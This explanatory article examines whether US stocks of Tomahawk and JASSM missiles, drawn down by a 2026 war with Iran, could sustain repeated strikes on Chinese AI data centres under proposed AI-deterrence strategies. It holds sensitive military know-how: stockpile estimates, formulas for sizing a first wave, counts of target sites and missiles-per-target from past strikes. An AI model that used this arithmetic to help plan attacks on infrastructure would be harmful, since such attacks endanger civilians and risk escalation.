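# Precision munition stockpiles and the sustainability of repeated strikes on AI facilities

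## The missiles, and the proposal to strike AI facilities

A precision munition is a bomb or missile that steers itself to a chosen point. Many in United States service are ordinary bombs fitted with a guidance kit, which an aircraft has to carry fairly close to the target. A few types, called standoff missiles, fly hundreds of miles under their own power, so the ship or aircraft that launches them can stay outside most of the enemy's air defences. They cost millions of dollars each, and factories make them slowly. The stockpile of a given type is the number the armed forces own, wherever the missiles are and whatever they are for. The Pentagon classifies that number, but outsiders can estimate it from budget documents.

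Since 2025 some strategists have discussed using such missiles to destroy the data centres that train or run a rival country's most advanced AI models (AI facilities, for short). American writers usually have China in mind. Much of the argument over this idea is about escalation, since both countries have nuclear weapons and a strike on either one's territory could start a general war. A narrower question is whether the United States has enough missiles. This matters because China could rebuild, and the United States may run out of missiles if it has to strike repeatedly.

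### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known statement of the idea is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers what happens if one state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. If that state succeeds and keeps control of the system, its rivals have to fear for their survival. If it loses control in its hurry, everyone is in danger. The rivals therefore have a reason to act before the project is finished.

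Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the forecast that countries will forcibly stop each other from racing, by cyberattacks on data centres or even by kinetic (physically destructive) strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure used for training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stalemate mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a crash programme has less reason to start one. Physical attack is at the extreme end of a range of measures that starts with covert interference in training runs.

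Even if the theory holds and no missile is ever fired, the size of the attacker's stockpile matters, because a threat deters only as far as the other side believes it, and the other side can estimate how many strikes the stockpile would support. A government that expected to lose its existing data centres and then rebuild without further attack might decide that the loss was bearable. It would probably think harder if it expected each replacement to be destroyed as well.

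### What the CNAS report recommends

The proposal became news in the late summer of 2026 through *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. AGI means AI that matches human ability across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes that it exists or is close, without forecasting that it will arrive. He doubts that building it first would automatically bring dominance, and he thinks that AGI is not, or not yet, the guiding aim of China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

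None of Stokes's nine closing recommendations is to strike China. The closest is for the government to rehearse, in an exercise, when and how it might step in to "stop China from developing AGI". The exercise would test whether stepping in makes sense, and the players could easily decide that it does not. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing, better ways to track progress towards AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

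Stokes discusses strikes as one option for a state that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* continues the quotation to a final option, kinetic attack, which Stokes says would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". Wilkins also quotes his most widely repeated line, that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". This is a rather thin claim about feasibility, since it leaves open how many munitions would be needed and for how long.

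Stokes went a little further when he discussed the report at an online event on 3 September, though he still called only for planning. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should examine scenarios in which Washington might try to disrupt a Chinese AGI effort.

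Much of this was missing from the coverage. Wilkins opens with an official who wants to bomb the data centres "to smithereens", and TechRadar's headline is in the imperative. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is more careful, and the line beneath it mentions only espionage and cyber options. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, calls the discussion a "recommendation" by the think tank. It was not a recommendation, and it should not be attributed to CNAS, which takes no institutional positions. According to the standing notice that CNAS (2025) prints with its work, the content reflects only its authors' views.

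The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded most harshly. Its editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treats the report as advocacy and likens talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. This is an unfair reading of Stokes, but the editorial is right that CNAS is close to government. CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and officials sometimes consider options that outside analysts have studied.

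### Destruction, delay and denial

"Stop China from developing AGI" could describe at least three military tasks, and they differ enormously in what they cost.

- **Destruction:** the attacker puts a fixed list of existing sites out of action, once. Whatever China builds afterwards falls outside the task.
- **Delay:** the attacker keeps the programme from recovering for a stated time, say two years.
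- **Denial:** the attacker keeps China below some level of computing capacity with no end date, and destroys new capacity as it comes into use.

Destruction takes one coordinated round of strikes, or wave. Delay and denial add follow-up waves against rebuilt or new sites, although one wave may be enough for a short delay if rebuilding takes longer than the time the attacker wants to gain. A series of strikes with no set end is a suppression campaign.

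A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *S* be the missiles that the United States can spare at the start, after setting aside those that its other war plans depend on. Let *F* be the number that the first wave uses, *c* the number that follow-up waves use each year, and *p* the number of new missiles that it can spare for the campaign each year. Then the conditions are roughly:

- destruction: *S* ≥ *F*
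- delay of *T* years, with follow-up waves throughout: *S* + *pT* ≥ *F* + *cT*
- denial: *S* ≥ *F*, and also *p* ≥ *c*

If follow-up waves use missiles faster than new ones arrive, the campaign runs out of missiles after (*S* − *F*) / (*c* − *p*) years. With invented numbers, a country that can spare 1,000 missiles (*S*), fires 600 in the first wave (*F*), then uses 500 a year (*c*) and receives 300 a year (*p*) could sustain the campaign for two years. Doubling the initial stock to 2,000 would extend that to seven years. This is a long delay but not denial, which eventually depends on the rate of production rather than the size of the stockpile.

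This is crude because it treats all missiles as interchangeable and both rates as steady, and assumes that the attacker has enough ships and aircraft to launch what it owns. A defender who spreads computing capacity over more and smaller sites would also push *c* up. But it shows that the United States may have enough missiles to destroy China's data centres and still have far too few to deny China computing capacity over time.

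The timing of a first wave also affects the missile count. Stokes distinguishes a phase in which one state is on the cusp of AGI from a phase in which it already has AGI, but warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. A planner who cannot tell when AGI has arrived would have to hold missiles back for an unknown date, perhaps for years. A strike after AGI's arrival would achieve less, because the owner can copy a trained model's files to another site. Destroying data centres would remove the means of running the model at scale without necessarily destroying the model.

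### Four missiles

Four types of missile matter most for the estimate. The Tomahawk is the Navy's long-range cruise missile for targets on land. JASSM, the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, is its stealthy air-launched counterpart, and JASSM-ER is a longer-range version. LRASM, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, is related to JASSM and has sensors for finding ships.

| Missile | Launcher | Range | Warhead | Type of target | Approximate unit cost |
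|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Ships and submarines | About 1,000 miles | 1,000-pound class | Land | $2–3.5 million, depending on the year's order |
| JASSM | Bombers and fighters | More than 230 miles | 1,000 pounds | Land | Older stock, no current price |
| JASSM-ER | Bombers and fighters | More than 575 miles | 1,000 pounds | Land | $2.6 million |
| LRASM | Bombers and carrier-based fighters | More than 230 miles | 1,000 pounds | Ships | A little over $3 million |

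The published ranges of the air-launched missiles are minimums, and the real ranges may be much longer. The JASSM-ER price is what Mark Cancian and Chris Park give for current JASSM purchases in *Last Rounds?*, a study of American munitions from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The Tomahawk and LRASM prices are rougher, and unit costs change from year to year.

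The Tomahawk has been in service since the 1980s and was first used in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to CSIS, it is appealing because a ship can move into firing position without another country's permission and wait there for a long time. JASSM was first used in combat in 2018, against chemical weapons facilities in Syria. The baseline version remains useful because the missiles typically have a shelf life of 20 years, but its shorter range forces the launching aircraft to fly much closer to the target. An "extreme range" version is in development, but none had been delivered by April 2026.

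LRASM is on the list because missiles that sink ships would be very valuable in a war over Taiwan, although nobody would choose it to strike a data centre. The Army's new Precision Strike Missile plays little part in the estimate. It flies more than 500 kilometres, but it is launched from the ground, so it needs friendly territory within range of the target.

### Why the expensive missile is the default

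Standoff missiles cost far more than guided bombs with the same payload, and the extra money buys the ability to strike from farther away. CSIS compares a JASSM with a bomb that carries a Joint Direct Attack Munition kit, the standard American guidance kit for bombs. Both deliver a 1,000-pound payload accurately, but the bomb costs less than $100,000 and the missile costs at least 26 times as much.

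An air force needs air superiority to use guided bombs in quantity, because its aircraft must fly near the targets day after day without heavy losses. An attacker doesn't have air superiority at first against a country with working air defences, so it begins with standoff missiles, uses some of them to break the defences, and switches to bombs as flying becomes safer.

The United States did this against Iran in 2026. CSIS reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, or over 330 a day. They used a high share of costly long-range weapons only in the first few days, then kept them mainly for targets too distant or too well defended for anything else. Press reports count roughly 2,100 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs used. Even if each had hit a separate target, they would account for only about a sixth of the targets struck.

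That ratio should not be applied to China, which CSIS describes as having strong air defences and a large inventory of long-range cruise and ballistic missiles. The defences would delay the switch to cheap bombs, perhaps for the whole campaign. The missiles would threaten the ships and air bases needed to launch an American attack, which is another reason to launch from far away. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that most Chinese data centres will be inside China's borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A careful estimate should therefore assume that every site requires standoff weapons, unless there is some reason to think that cheaper ones would get through.

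### The Iran war

The war with Iran matters here twice. It used up many of the missiles in question, and it produced the first well-documented attacks on large commercial data centres in wartime. The main dates of its opening phase are these:

- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel attack Iran. The American campaign has the name Operation Epic Fury. In the first four days Iran fires more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in reply.
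- **1 March:** Iranian drones damage three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.
- **After a week:** Iranian drone launches are down by 83 per cent and ballistic missile launches by 90 per cent.
- **About a month after the Amazon strikes:** An attack damages an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declares eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets.
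- **About 8 April:** A ceasefire takes effect after 39 days of American strikes.
- **24 April:** CSIS updates its study of the munitions used, with the operation paused in what it calls a shaky ceasefire.

The attacks in the Gulf show that a state at war will treat data centres as targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* records structural damage and interrupted power at the Amazon sites, and the Modern War Institute describes disruption to banks and payment platforms. But the attacks are weak evidence about a campaign against China. Iran hit commercial cloud sites in small neighbouring states, partly to punish American companies and the organisations that relied on them. It did not have to reach defended sites deep inside a large country or stop anyone from rebuilding.

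The ceasefire added no missiles to the stockpile, and any return to heavy strikes on Iran would draw it down further. CSIS judged in April that the United States had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario. It was more concerned about a later war, especially one with China, for which the stockpile was already too small before the fighting with Iran began.

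## Estimating how many missiles the United States has left

The Pentagon keeps its missile totals secret, but it must report to Congress how many missiles it is buying, what they cost and when they should arrive, and most of those reports are public. An outsider can add up twenty years of deliveries, subtract what the armed forces have fired, and get a rough total. CSIS has published such totals several times since the war with Iran began. Press reports mix them with figures from anonymous officials, and the results look inconsistent. In the second half of 2026, a reader could find claims that the United States had fired a third of its Tomahawks, nearly half of them, or virtually all of its long-range missiles. Much of this disagreement arises because the sources were counting different missiles.

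### The CSIS method

CSIS works from two forms in the annual defence budget, in four steps:

1. Exhibit P-5 lists how many missiles of each version the armed forces bought, and at what price. CSIS leaves out missiles bought for foreign customers or for research.
2. Exhibit P-21 gives the delivery schedule. CSIS assumes that a missile lasts 20 years, so it counts everything delivered in or after fiscal year 2005.
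3. It deducts 5 per cent of all deliveries for training, for test firings from production batches, and for other uses outside combat.
4. It subtracts the missiles that American forces fired in earlier campaigns, and any that the United States gave to Ukraine from its own stocks.

As a formula:

stock = 0.95 × deliveries since fiscal 2005 − missiles fired or given away

The budget papers can't show how many missiles American forces fired at Iran, so CSIS estimated the number for most of the munitions it studied from Pentagon releases, data from Gulf countries, the forces in the region and past patterns of use. For Tomahawk and JASSM, it used numbers that defence officials had reportedly shared, so its agreement with the New York Times on how many JASSMs American forces fired is not independent confirmation. Altman (2026), in *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed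 In New Report*, cautioned that his publication could not independently verify CSIS's figures for munitions used.

The estimate of the prewar stockpile is more reliable, but it has weaknesses too. The April count included missiles that the Pentagon, in June 2025, expected to receive by February 2026, so any late deliveries would make the total too high. The 20-year rule is also crude, because the Navy upgrades older Tomahawks to extend their lives. CSIS rightly doesn't count an upgraded missile as a new one, but a strict 20-year limit would also exclude a missile whose life the Navy had just extended.

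### Tomahawk: a third or a half?

CSIS puts the prewar stock at about 3,100 Tomahawks. Its *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* lists at least 135 fired against the Houthis in Yemen under President Biden, 24 during the Twelve-Day War of 2025, and 16 against Islamic State sites in Nigeria that Christmas, a total of at least 175. For 3,100 to remain after those firings and the 5 per cent deduction for tests and training, the Navy must have received about 3,450 missiles since fiscal 2005. Counting older campaigns, such as Libya in 2011, would raise that figure. If the deduction were 10 per cent, the prewar stock would be about 170 missiles smaller, a small difference compared with the uncertainty over how many Tomahawks the Navy fired at Iran.

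The Washington Post reported that the United States used more than 850 missiles in the first month, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that it had used more than 1,000 by the ceasefire. Subtracting 1,000 from a stockpile of 3,100 leaves about 2,100.

CSIS updated its count on 10 November 2026. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, describes some American stocks as being in good shape, others as not, and a few as critically short. According to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), an automated news report on the update, destroyers and submarines had fired an estimated third of the prewar Tomahawks. That is a little over 1,000 of 3,100, so the estimate had hardly changed since April. Either the Navy fired few Tomahawks after the ceasefire, or CSIS had no new figure.

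Some accounts start from a larger Tomahawk stock. The Bloomberg report *U.S. deploys bulk of stealthy long-range missile for Iran war* (Doyle, 2026) puts it at about 4,000, and Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) cites a Washington Post range of 3,100 to 4,500. These totals may not contradict the CSIS figure, because they don't all cover the same missiles. Doyle's 4,000 includes older models and anti-ship variants, whereas CSIS excludes missiles past their shelf life and discusses the anti-ship Tomahawk separately, alongside LRASM. If the highest figure is right, about 3,500 Tomahawks remain, but some of them are probably old or designed to hit ships.

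A claim from August is harder to reconcile with the CSIS count. *US used nearly all missile stockpiles in Iran war* (Kogan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the United States had used nearly half of its worldwide Tomahawk stockpile, and *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?* (Goff, 2026) gave a similar share two days later. Half of a starting stock of 3,100 would be 1,550, about 500 more than CSIS counts, and half of 4,000 would be 2,000, so a larger starting stock makes the claim less plausible.

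The officials' claim could still be right if the Navy fired several hundred more Tomahawks after April than the published figures show, or if the officials measured against a smaller total, such as the missiles fit for use at the time. If about 2,100 Tomahawks are left, then 1,000 is nearly half of the remaining stock, and someone may have mistaken that for half of the original stock.

CSIS's estimate of one third is the better central estimate, because anyone can check the budget documents behind its starting number. But the people who spoke to Reuters were reportedly familiar with the classified data, while CSIS has to rely on what such people tell the press. Their figure, which would leave about 1,600 Tomahawks, could still be right.

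### JASSM: two versions in one total

Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026), citing the April CSIS study, gives a prewar JASSM stock of 4,400 and more than 1,100 fired, which leaves fewer than 3,300. Some of those may be shorter-range missiles, because the 4,400 appears to combine the baseline JASSM with the JASSM-ER, which has more than twice the published range.

Bloomberg's source, an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, put the prewar stock of JASSM-ERs at 2,300. If both numbers are right, the other 2,100 missiles were baseline JASSMs. This split depends on one anonymous figure, so it helps to check the total against purchases. Doyle reported that the United States has funded more than 6,200 JASSMs since 2009, and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts average purchases at nearly 500 a year over the past decade. If the last three years' purchases, about 1,500 missiles,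 had not arrived when the war began, about 4,700 had been delivered. Subtracting 5 per cent, and the 47 that American aircraft fired in the January 2026 raid to capture Venezuela's president, leaves about 4,400. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, since the three-year lag is a guess and the sum omits missiles bought before 2009. Still, the result suggests that 4,400 is about right for both versions together and much too high for the JASSM-ER alone.

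The missiles fired at Iran were mostly, perhaps entirely, the longer-range version. Doyle counted more than 1,000 JASSM-ERs fired in the first four weeks, and the New York Times counted around 1,100 by late April. Those 1,100 missiles are a quarter of all JASSMs but almost half of the JASSM-ERs, which explains the headline of Dawn's summary of the Times investigation, *US has used half of its stealth missiles in Iran war* (2026). Subtracting 1,100 from 2,300 JASSM-ERs leaves 1,200, which is consistent with the investigation's finding that the number used was close to the number remaining.

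In its November update, CSIS estimated that bombers and fighters had used around a third of the prewar JASSMs. A third of 4,400 is nearly 1,500, almost 400 more than the spring count. American aircraft may have fired more after the ceasefire, but Axios was still attributing a figure of "more than 1,100" to CSIS in September, the sixth month of the war. It seems more likely that CSIS rounded up. It had already put JASSM, Tomahawk and the Navy's interceptors in a group of munitions of which the United States had used "about one-third", and it may have rounded JASSM's share up from a quarter to match the others. If the United States did use a full third, and all of the extra missiles were JASSM-ERs, only about 800 JASSM-ERs remain.

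### The missiles taken from the Pacific

On 4 April, Bloomberg's Doyle reported that only about 425 JASSM-ERs would remain available for the whole world outside the Iran war, roughly enough for a single mission by 17 B-1B bombers. According to his source, an order went out at the end of March to pull the missiles from Pacific stockpiles. Others came from facilities elsewhere, including the continental United States. All of them were to go to bases under Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, or to the airfield at Fairford in Britain.

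This looks incompatible with 1,200 JASSM-ERs remaining, but Bloomberg was counting missiles committed to the war, and Doyle noted that committing them did not mean that all would be used. The ceasefire took effect about four days after his report. Combining his figures with the number fired by late April gives this breakdown of the prewar stock:

| Status of JASSM-ERs after the spring transfers | Approximate number |
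|---|---|
| Fired at Iran | 1,100 |
| Committed to the Iran war but not fired | 700 |
| Available to the rest of the world | 425 |
| Unserviceable | 75 |
| Prewar total | 2,300 |

The 700 is the total minus the other three rows. Those missiles still exist, and the Air Force could fly them back to the Pacific, but a commander there can't load them until it does.

The transfers also included the baseline JASSM, which has a shorter range. Bloomberg's source said that about two-thirds of American stocks of the two versions combined had been committed to the war. If that means two-thirds of 4,400, then about 2,900 missiles were committed, roughly 1,800 JASSM-ERs and 1,100 baseline JASSMs. That would leave perhaps 1,000 baseline missiles for other regions. This is a rough inference from a rounded fraction, but it suggests that planners were drawing heavily on both versions even though the bombers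 were mostly firing one.

### LRASM

The remaining LRASM stock is much easier to estimate. CSIS groups the missile with other long-range anti-ship munitions that the United States has used against Iran in small numbers or not at all. The stock should therefore be close to its prewar level, plus any deliveries since.

The prewar level of LRASM is hard to establish because CSIS counted only the seven munitions used heavily against Iran, and LRASM was not one of them. The same four steps would work for LRASM, using its own lines in the Navy and Air Force budgets. CSIS warns that existing anti-ship stocks would dwindle rapidly in a war against a naval power like China, so the number can't be large relative to the need. The missing figure matters little for a strike on AI facilities, since a planner would keep LRASM for ships.

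### What "virtually all" meant

The August claim that the United States had used virtually all of its long-range missiles can't have covered every type, because it came from the same Reuters reporting as the claim about half of the Tomahawks. FBC News' *US has used 'virtually all' of its long-range precision missiles* (2026), which carries the Reuters text, identifies the missiles in its second paragraph as principally two ground-launched Army weapons, the Precision Strike Missile and the older Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS). Two of Reuters's sources said that the United States had used virtually all of these.

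Headlines omitted the qualification. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* is typical. The same thing happened with the CSIS update in November, which Interfax covered under the headline *Пентагон израсходовал запасы критически важных ракет большой дальности* ("The Pentagon has used up its stocks of critically important long-range missiles"). According to the article itself, CSIS found from data up to 3 November that the United States had used between a third and two-thirds of its key munitions, and rated Tomahawk, JASSM and the Precision Strike Missile as heavily used and only partly replaceable by other weapons.

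Sources disagree about how many missiles the Army has left. In April, one Army official reportedly said it had used all its Precision Strike Missiles, while others said some remained. CSIS estimated that the Army had fired 40 to 70 of about 90, and that as many as 800 ATACMS were still available. The New York Times reported that more than 1,000 missiles of the two types had been used, nearly all of which would have been ATACMS. The August report implies that few of the remaining ATACMS lasted the summer, or that the CSIS estimate was too high. This uncertainty has little effect on the estimate for a campaign against China, because both missiles are ground-launched and ATACMS has an even shorter range than the Precision Strike Missile, at about 300 kilometres.

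### The administration's denials

The Trump administration denies that there is a shortage. In May, when Altman asked about the CSIS findings, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the armed forces had everything they needed and a deep arsenal. In August the White House answered Reuters with a statement from Trump that the country had "far more munitions than anyone in the world". On 3 September, according to Axios, Trump called reports of low stocks "actually treasonous" and claimed "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition".

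None of these statements gives a number for any type of missile, so they can't be checked against the CSIS count. They could be true of ammunition in general even if, as estimated, a third of the Tomahawks are gone. CSIS agrees that the United States has plenty of guided bombs and other short-range weapons, and enough of everything to keep fighting Iran.

Other parts of the administration have been more candid. Park quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that replenishment would take "months and years", depending on the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that stocks are nearly unlimited. The Navy's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 785 Tomahawks, after a decade in which purchases averaged 86 a year. A government that wants to deter China has reason to overstate its stocks, while officials who want more missiles, or a shorter war, have reason to understate them.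 The budget request is better evidence than either side's statements because the Navy is asking Congress to pay for the missiles.

### How much of the stockpile a commander could use

Even an accurate count of the stockpile would overstate how many missiles are available for a strike, because it would include some that commanders could not fire that day.

Some missiles in the stockpile are broken or being upgraded. The 75 JASSM-ERs that Bloomberg reported as unserviceable were about 3 per cent of the prewar stock. The CSIS deduction of 5 per cent doesn't cover these, since it is for missiles used up in tests and training. Upgrades may matter more for Tomahawk. A missile can't be on a ship while it is being upgraded, and Doyle reported that about 240 older Tomahawks went through an upgrade in 2025, compared with only about 100 newly built.

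A larger number of missiles are far from where they would be needed. CSIS noted that the 1,000 or so Tomahawks fired at Iran could account for nearly all of those available in the region, so American forces there may have come close to running out while two-thirds of the national stock was untouched. A fourth source in the Reuters report was less worried, because Central Command had been able to reload from American supplies around the world. But each reload takes missiles from another command, and in March some came from the Pacific. A strike on China would require moving missiles to the Pacific instead, perhaps quickly.

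Other missiles have too little range, most obviously the baseline JASSM, which the United States stopped buying about ten years ago. Fletcher (2026) reported in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* that the November update warned of having to fall back on munitions with ranges under 300 miles. CSIS counts JASSM among the long-range weapons, but the baseline version's published range is also under 300 miles, so it would be of little use against sites deep inside China. The oldest of these missiles are also reaching the end of their 20-year shelf life, so this part of the stockpile will shrink even if the United States fires none of them.

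Finally, US war plans already depend on many of the remaining missiles, especially for defending Taiwan. How many to reserve for those plans is a policy decision, so the estimates here do not subtract them.

### Low and high estimates

The table's estimates are the prewar stock minus the missiles fired. For Tomahawk, the low estimate assumes that the Navy fired nearly half of 3,100, and the high estimate assumes that it fired 1,000 out of 4,500. The best single estimate is about 2,100. For JASSM, the high estimates assume that 1,100 were fired, all of them JASSM-ERs. The low estimates assume that American aircraft fired a third of the combined stock, and that the missiles beyond those 1,100 were all of the version in that row. The same extra missiles can't belong to both versions, so the combined low estimate is higher than the sum of the two separate ones.

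These estimates do not include deliveries since February. Ynet's *US will need years to rebuild weapons stockpiles after Iran war* cites CSIS figures of 207 Tomahawks and 484 JASSMs for delivery in 2026. If those arrived evenly and on time, about 140 Tomahawks and 320 JASSMs reached the armed forces between the start of the war and early November. These deliveries help, but CSIS doesn't expect the Tomahawk stock to recover before late 2030.

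Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs are the missiles that matter most for a strike on AI facilities. The United States has an estimated 2,400 to 4,700 of them in total, with a best estimate of about 3,300. This total is an upper limit on *S*, the number of missiles the United States could spare at the start of a campaign, because *S* excludes any that are broken, out of position or reserved for another war.

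| Missile | Before the Iran war | Fired at Iran | Left: low | Left: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 3,100–4,500 | 1,000–1,500 | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| JASSM-ER | 2,300 | 1,100–1,500 | 800 | 1,200 |
| JASSM (baseline) | 2,100 | 0–400 | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Both JASSM versions | 4,400 | 1,100–1,500 | 2,900 | 3,300 |
| LRASM | Not in the CSIS count | Few or none | Near prewar level | Near prewar level |

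## How many missiles a first wave would need

A rough estimate of a first wave needs only three inputs:

*N* = *T* × *h* / *q*

- ***N*:** the missiles that the attacker launches at AI facilities
- ***T*:** the number of sites
- ***h*:** the hits wanted on each site
- ***q*:** the share of launched missiles that arrive and work, between 0 and 1

Dividing by *q* allows for losses. If four missiles in five get through, 10 hits take 12.5 launches on average.

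An error in *T* or *h* produces the same percentage error in *N*. An error of 0.1 in *q* matters more when *q* is low. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 12.5 per cent to *N*, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 25 per cent.

The formula omits two factors that raise the number of missiles needed. The first is random variation. *N* is an average, so an attacker who launches exactly *N* missiles should expect some sites to take fewer hits than planned. If each site needs 10 hits, *q* is 0.8, and each missile succeeds or fails independently, sending 13 missiles to a site gives about a 75 per cent chance of at least 10 hits, and sending 16 raises that to about 97 per cent. Sending 16 missiles to each of 30 sites takes 480, compared with 375 under the formula. The attacker could instead launch fewer and strike again wherever the first attempt fell short, but that requires time and good information about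 the damage.

The formula also excludes missiles fired at targets other than the AI facilities, such as air defences. So *N* is a minimum for *F*, the total number of missiles the first wave uses.

### How many sites

The number of missiles needed depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, defines a site as one or more nearby buildings that share an owner or operator and run chips specialised for AI. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses less than 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb. One site can therefore be a single hall or a large campus, which greatly affects *h*.

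Fairly few sites hold a large share of the world's AI computing capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the capacity of 13 large American sites at the equivalent of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 15 per cent of the world total. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global capacity.

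Capacity is uneven even among these sites. The latest version of the database covers 99 of them, whose computers can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest account for 28 per cent of that, averaging about 880 megawatts each, while the other 94 average about 120. If China's capacity has a similar distribution, an attacker who started with the largest sites would gain much less from each one after the first few. *T* therefore depends on the share of capacity the attacker wants to destroy, and raising that share from half to nine-tenths could easily more than double *T*.

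The public data are much worse for China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which presents Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Worldwide coverage is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 45 per cent for early November 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent, and warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity.

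Epoch's older dataset lists more than 500 clusters of AI chips and has more Chinese entries, but it can't support a count of Chinese sites either. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* marks it as deprecated, and the public version removes the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their specifications to one significant figure. *Coverage* estimates that the dataset captured 10 to 20 per cent of total Chinese computing performance between 2020 and 2024, but only about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China, and describes the coverage of Chinese companies as "particularly poor". The data can still support a ranking of countries, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper based on them, puts the United States first and China second.

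Another approach starts from China's total capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal chip imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and capacity that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are in data centres abroad, so destroying every AI facility in China would still leave Chinese companies with over a third of their capacity, unless the host countries or the owners cut them off.

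That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. One large Chinese site studied by Epoch has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. If every AI chip in China were in a site of that size, there would be about 18 sites. Many sites are surely smaller, so the number must be higher, and China has probably added capacity since ChinaTalk made its estimate. Several dozen targets seems a reasonable working figure for a first wave against most of China's large sites, especially if the attacker also wants to hit chip factories. The Modern War Institute also uses the figure of "a few dozen" for the very large campuses a country might come to depend on.

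Chinese policy could raise or lower the number of missiles needed. A vice-minister quoted in The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) described a nationwide computing grid spread across national, local and edge centres (small facilities close to their users), which suggests many sites. But Chinese companies are also building very large ones. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that one company has partly opened a one-gigawatt site for training its models. A few more sites that size would concentrate much of the capacity that matters for frontier training.

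Leaving a site off the list lowers *N* and makes the strike look easier, but the site keeps running. If an attacker knows of 30 sites and China has 40, the formula will count only the missiles needed for those 30. The wave could disable all 30 and still leave a quarter of China's sites running.

### How many hits on each site

No official source gives the number of missiles needed to put an AI data centre out of action. Missile totals from past strikes on other kinds of sites are a crude substitute, but anyone can check them.

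| Strike | Missiles launched | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Shayrat airfield, Syria, April 2017 | 59 | Aircraft, shelters, fuel and ammunition stores, air defences and radars |
| Barzeh research centre, Syria, April 2018 | 76 | A compact group of buildings |
| Him Shinshar storage site, Syria, April 2018 | 22 | A chemical weapons store |
| Him Shinshar bunker, Syria, April 2018 | 7 | A chemical weapons bunker |
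| Isfahan nuclear site, Iran, June 2025 | More than 24 | Surface infrastructure |

The Shayrat figure of 59 missiles, all Tomahawks, comes from the Pentagon's statement on the day of the strike. For the three chemical weapons sites, the Pentagon (2018) listed the missiles both by target and by the ships and aircraft that launched them. Both lists total 105 missiles: 66 Tomahawks, 19 JASSMs, and 20 British and French missiles.

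The Isfahan figure is less exact. The U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites* says only that a submarine launched "more than two dozen" Tomahawks there. Its total of about 75 guided weapons covers the whole operation, including 14 very large bombs dropped by B-2 bombers, so it is not a figure for Isfahan alone.

If Isfahan took 25 missiles, the five sites averaged about 38 each. But the largest total is almost 11 times the smallest, so the average isn't very informative. The totals count missiles launched, so they correspond to *h* / *q* rather than *h*. The difference should be small for the 2018 strikes, because the United States says every missile arrived.

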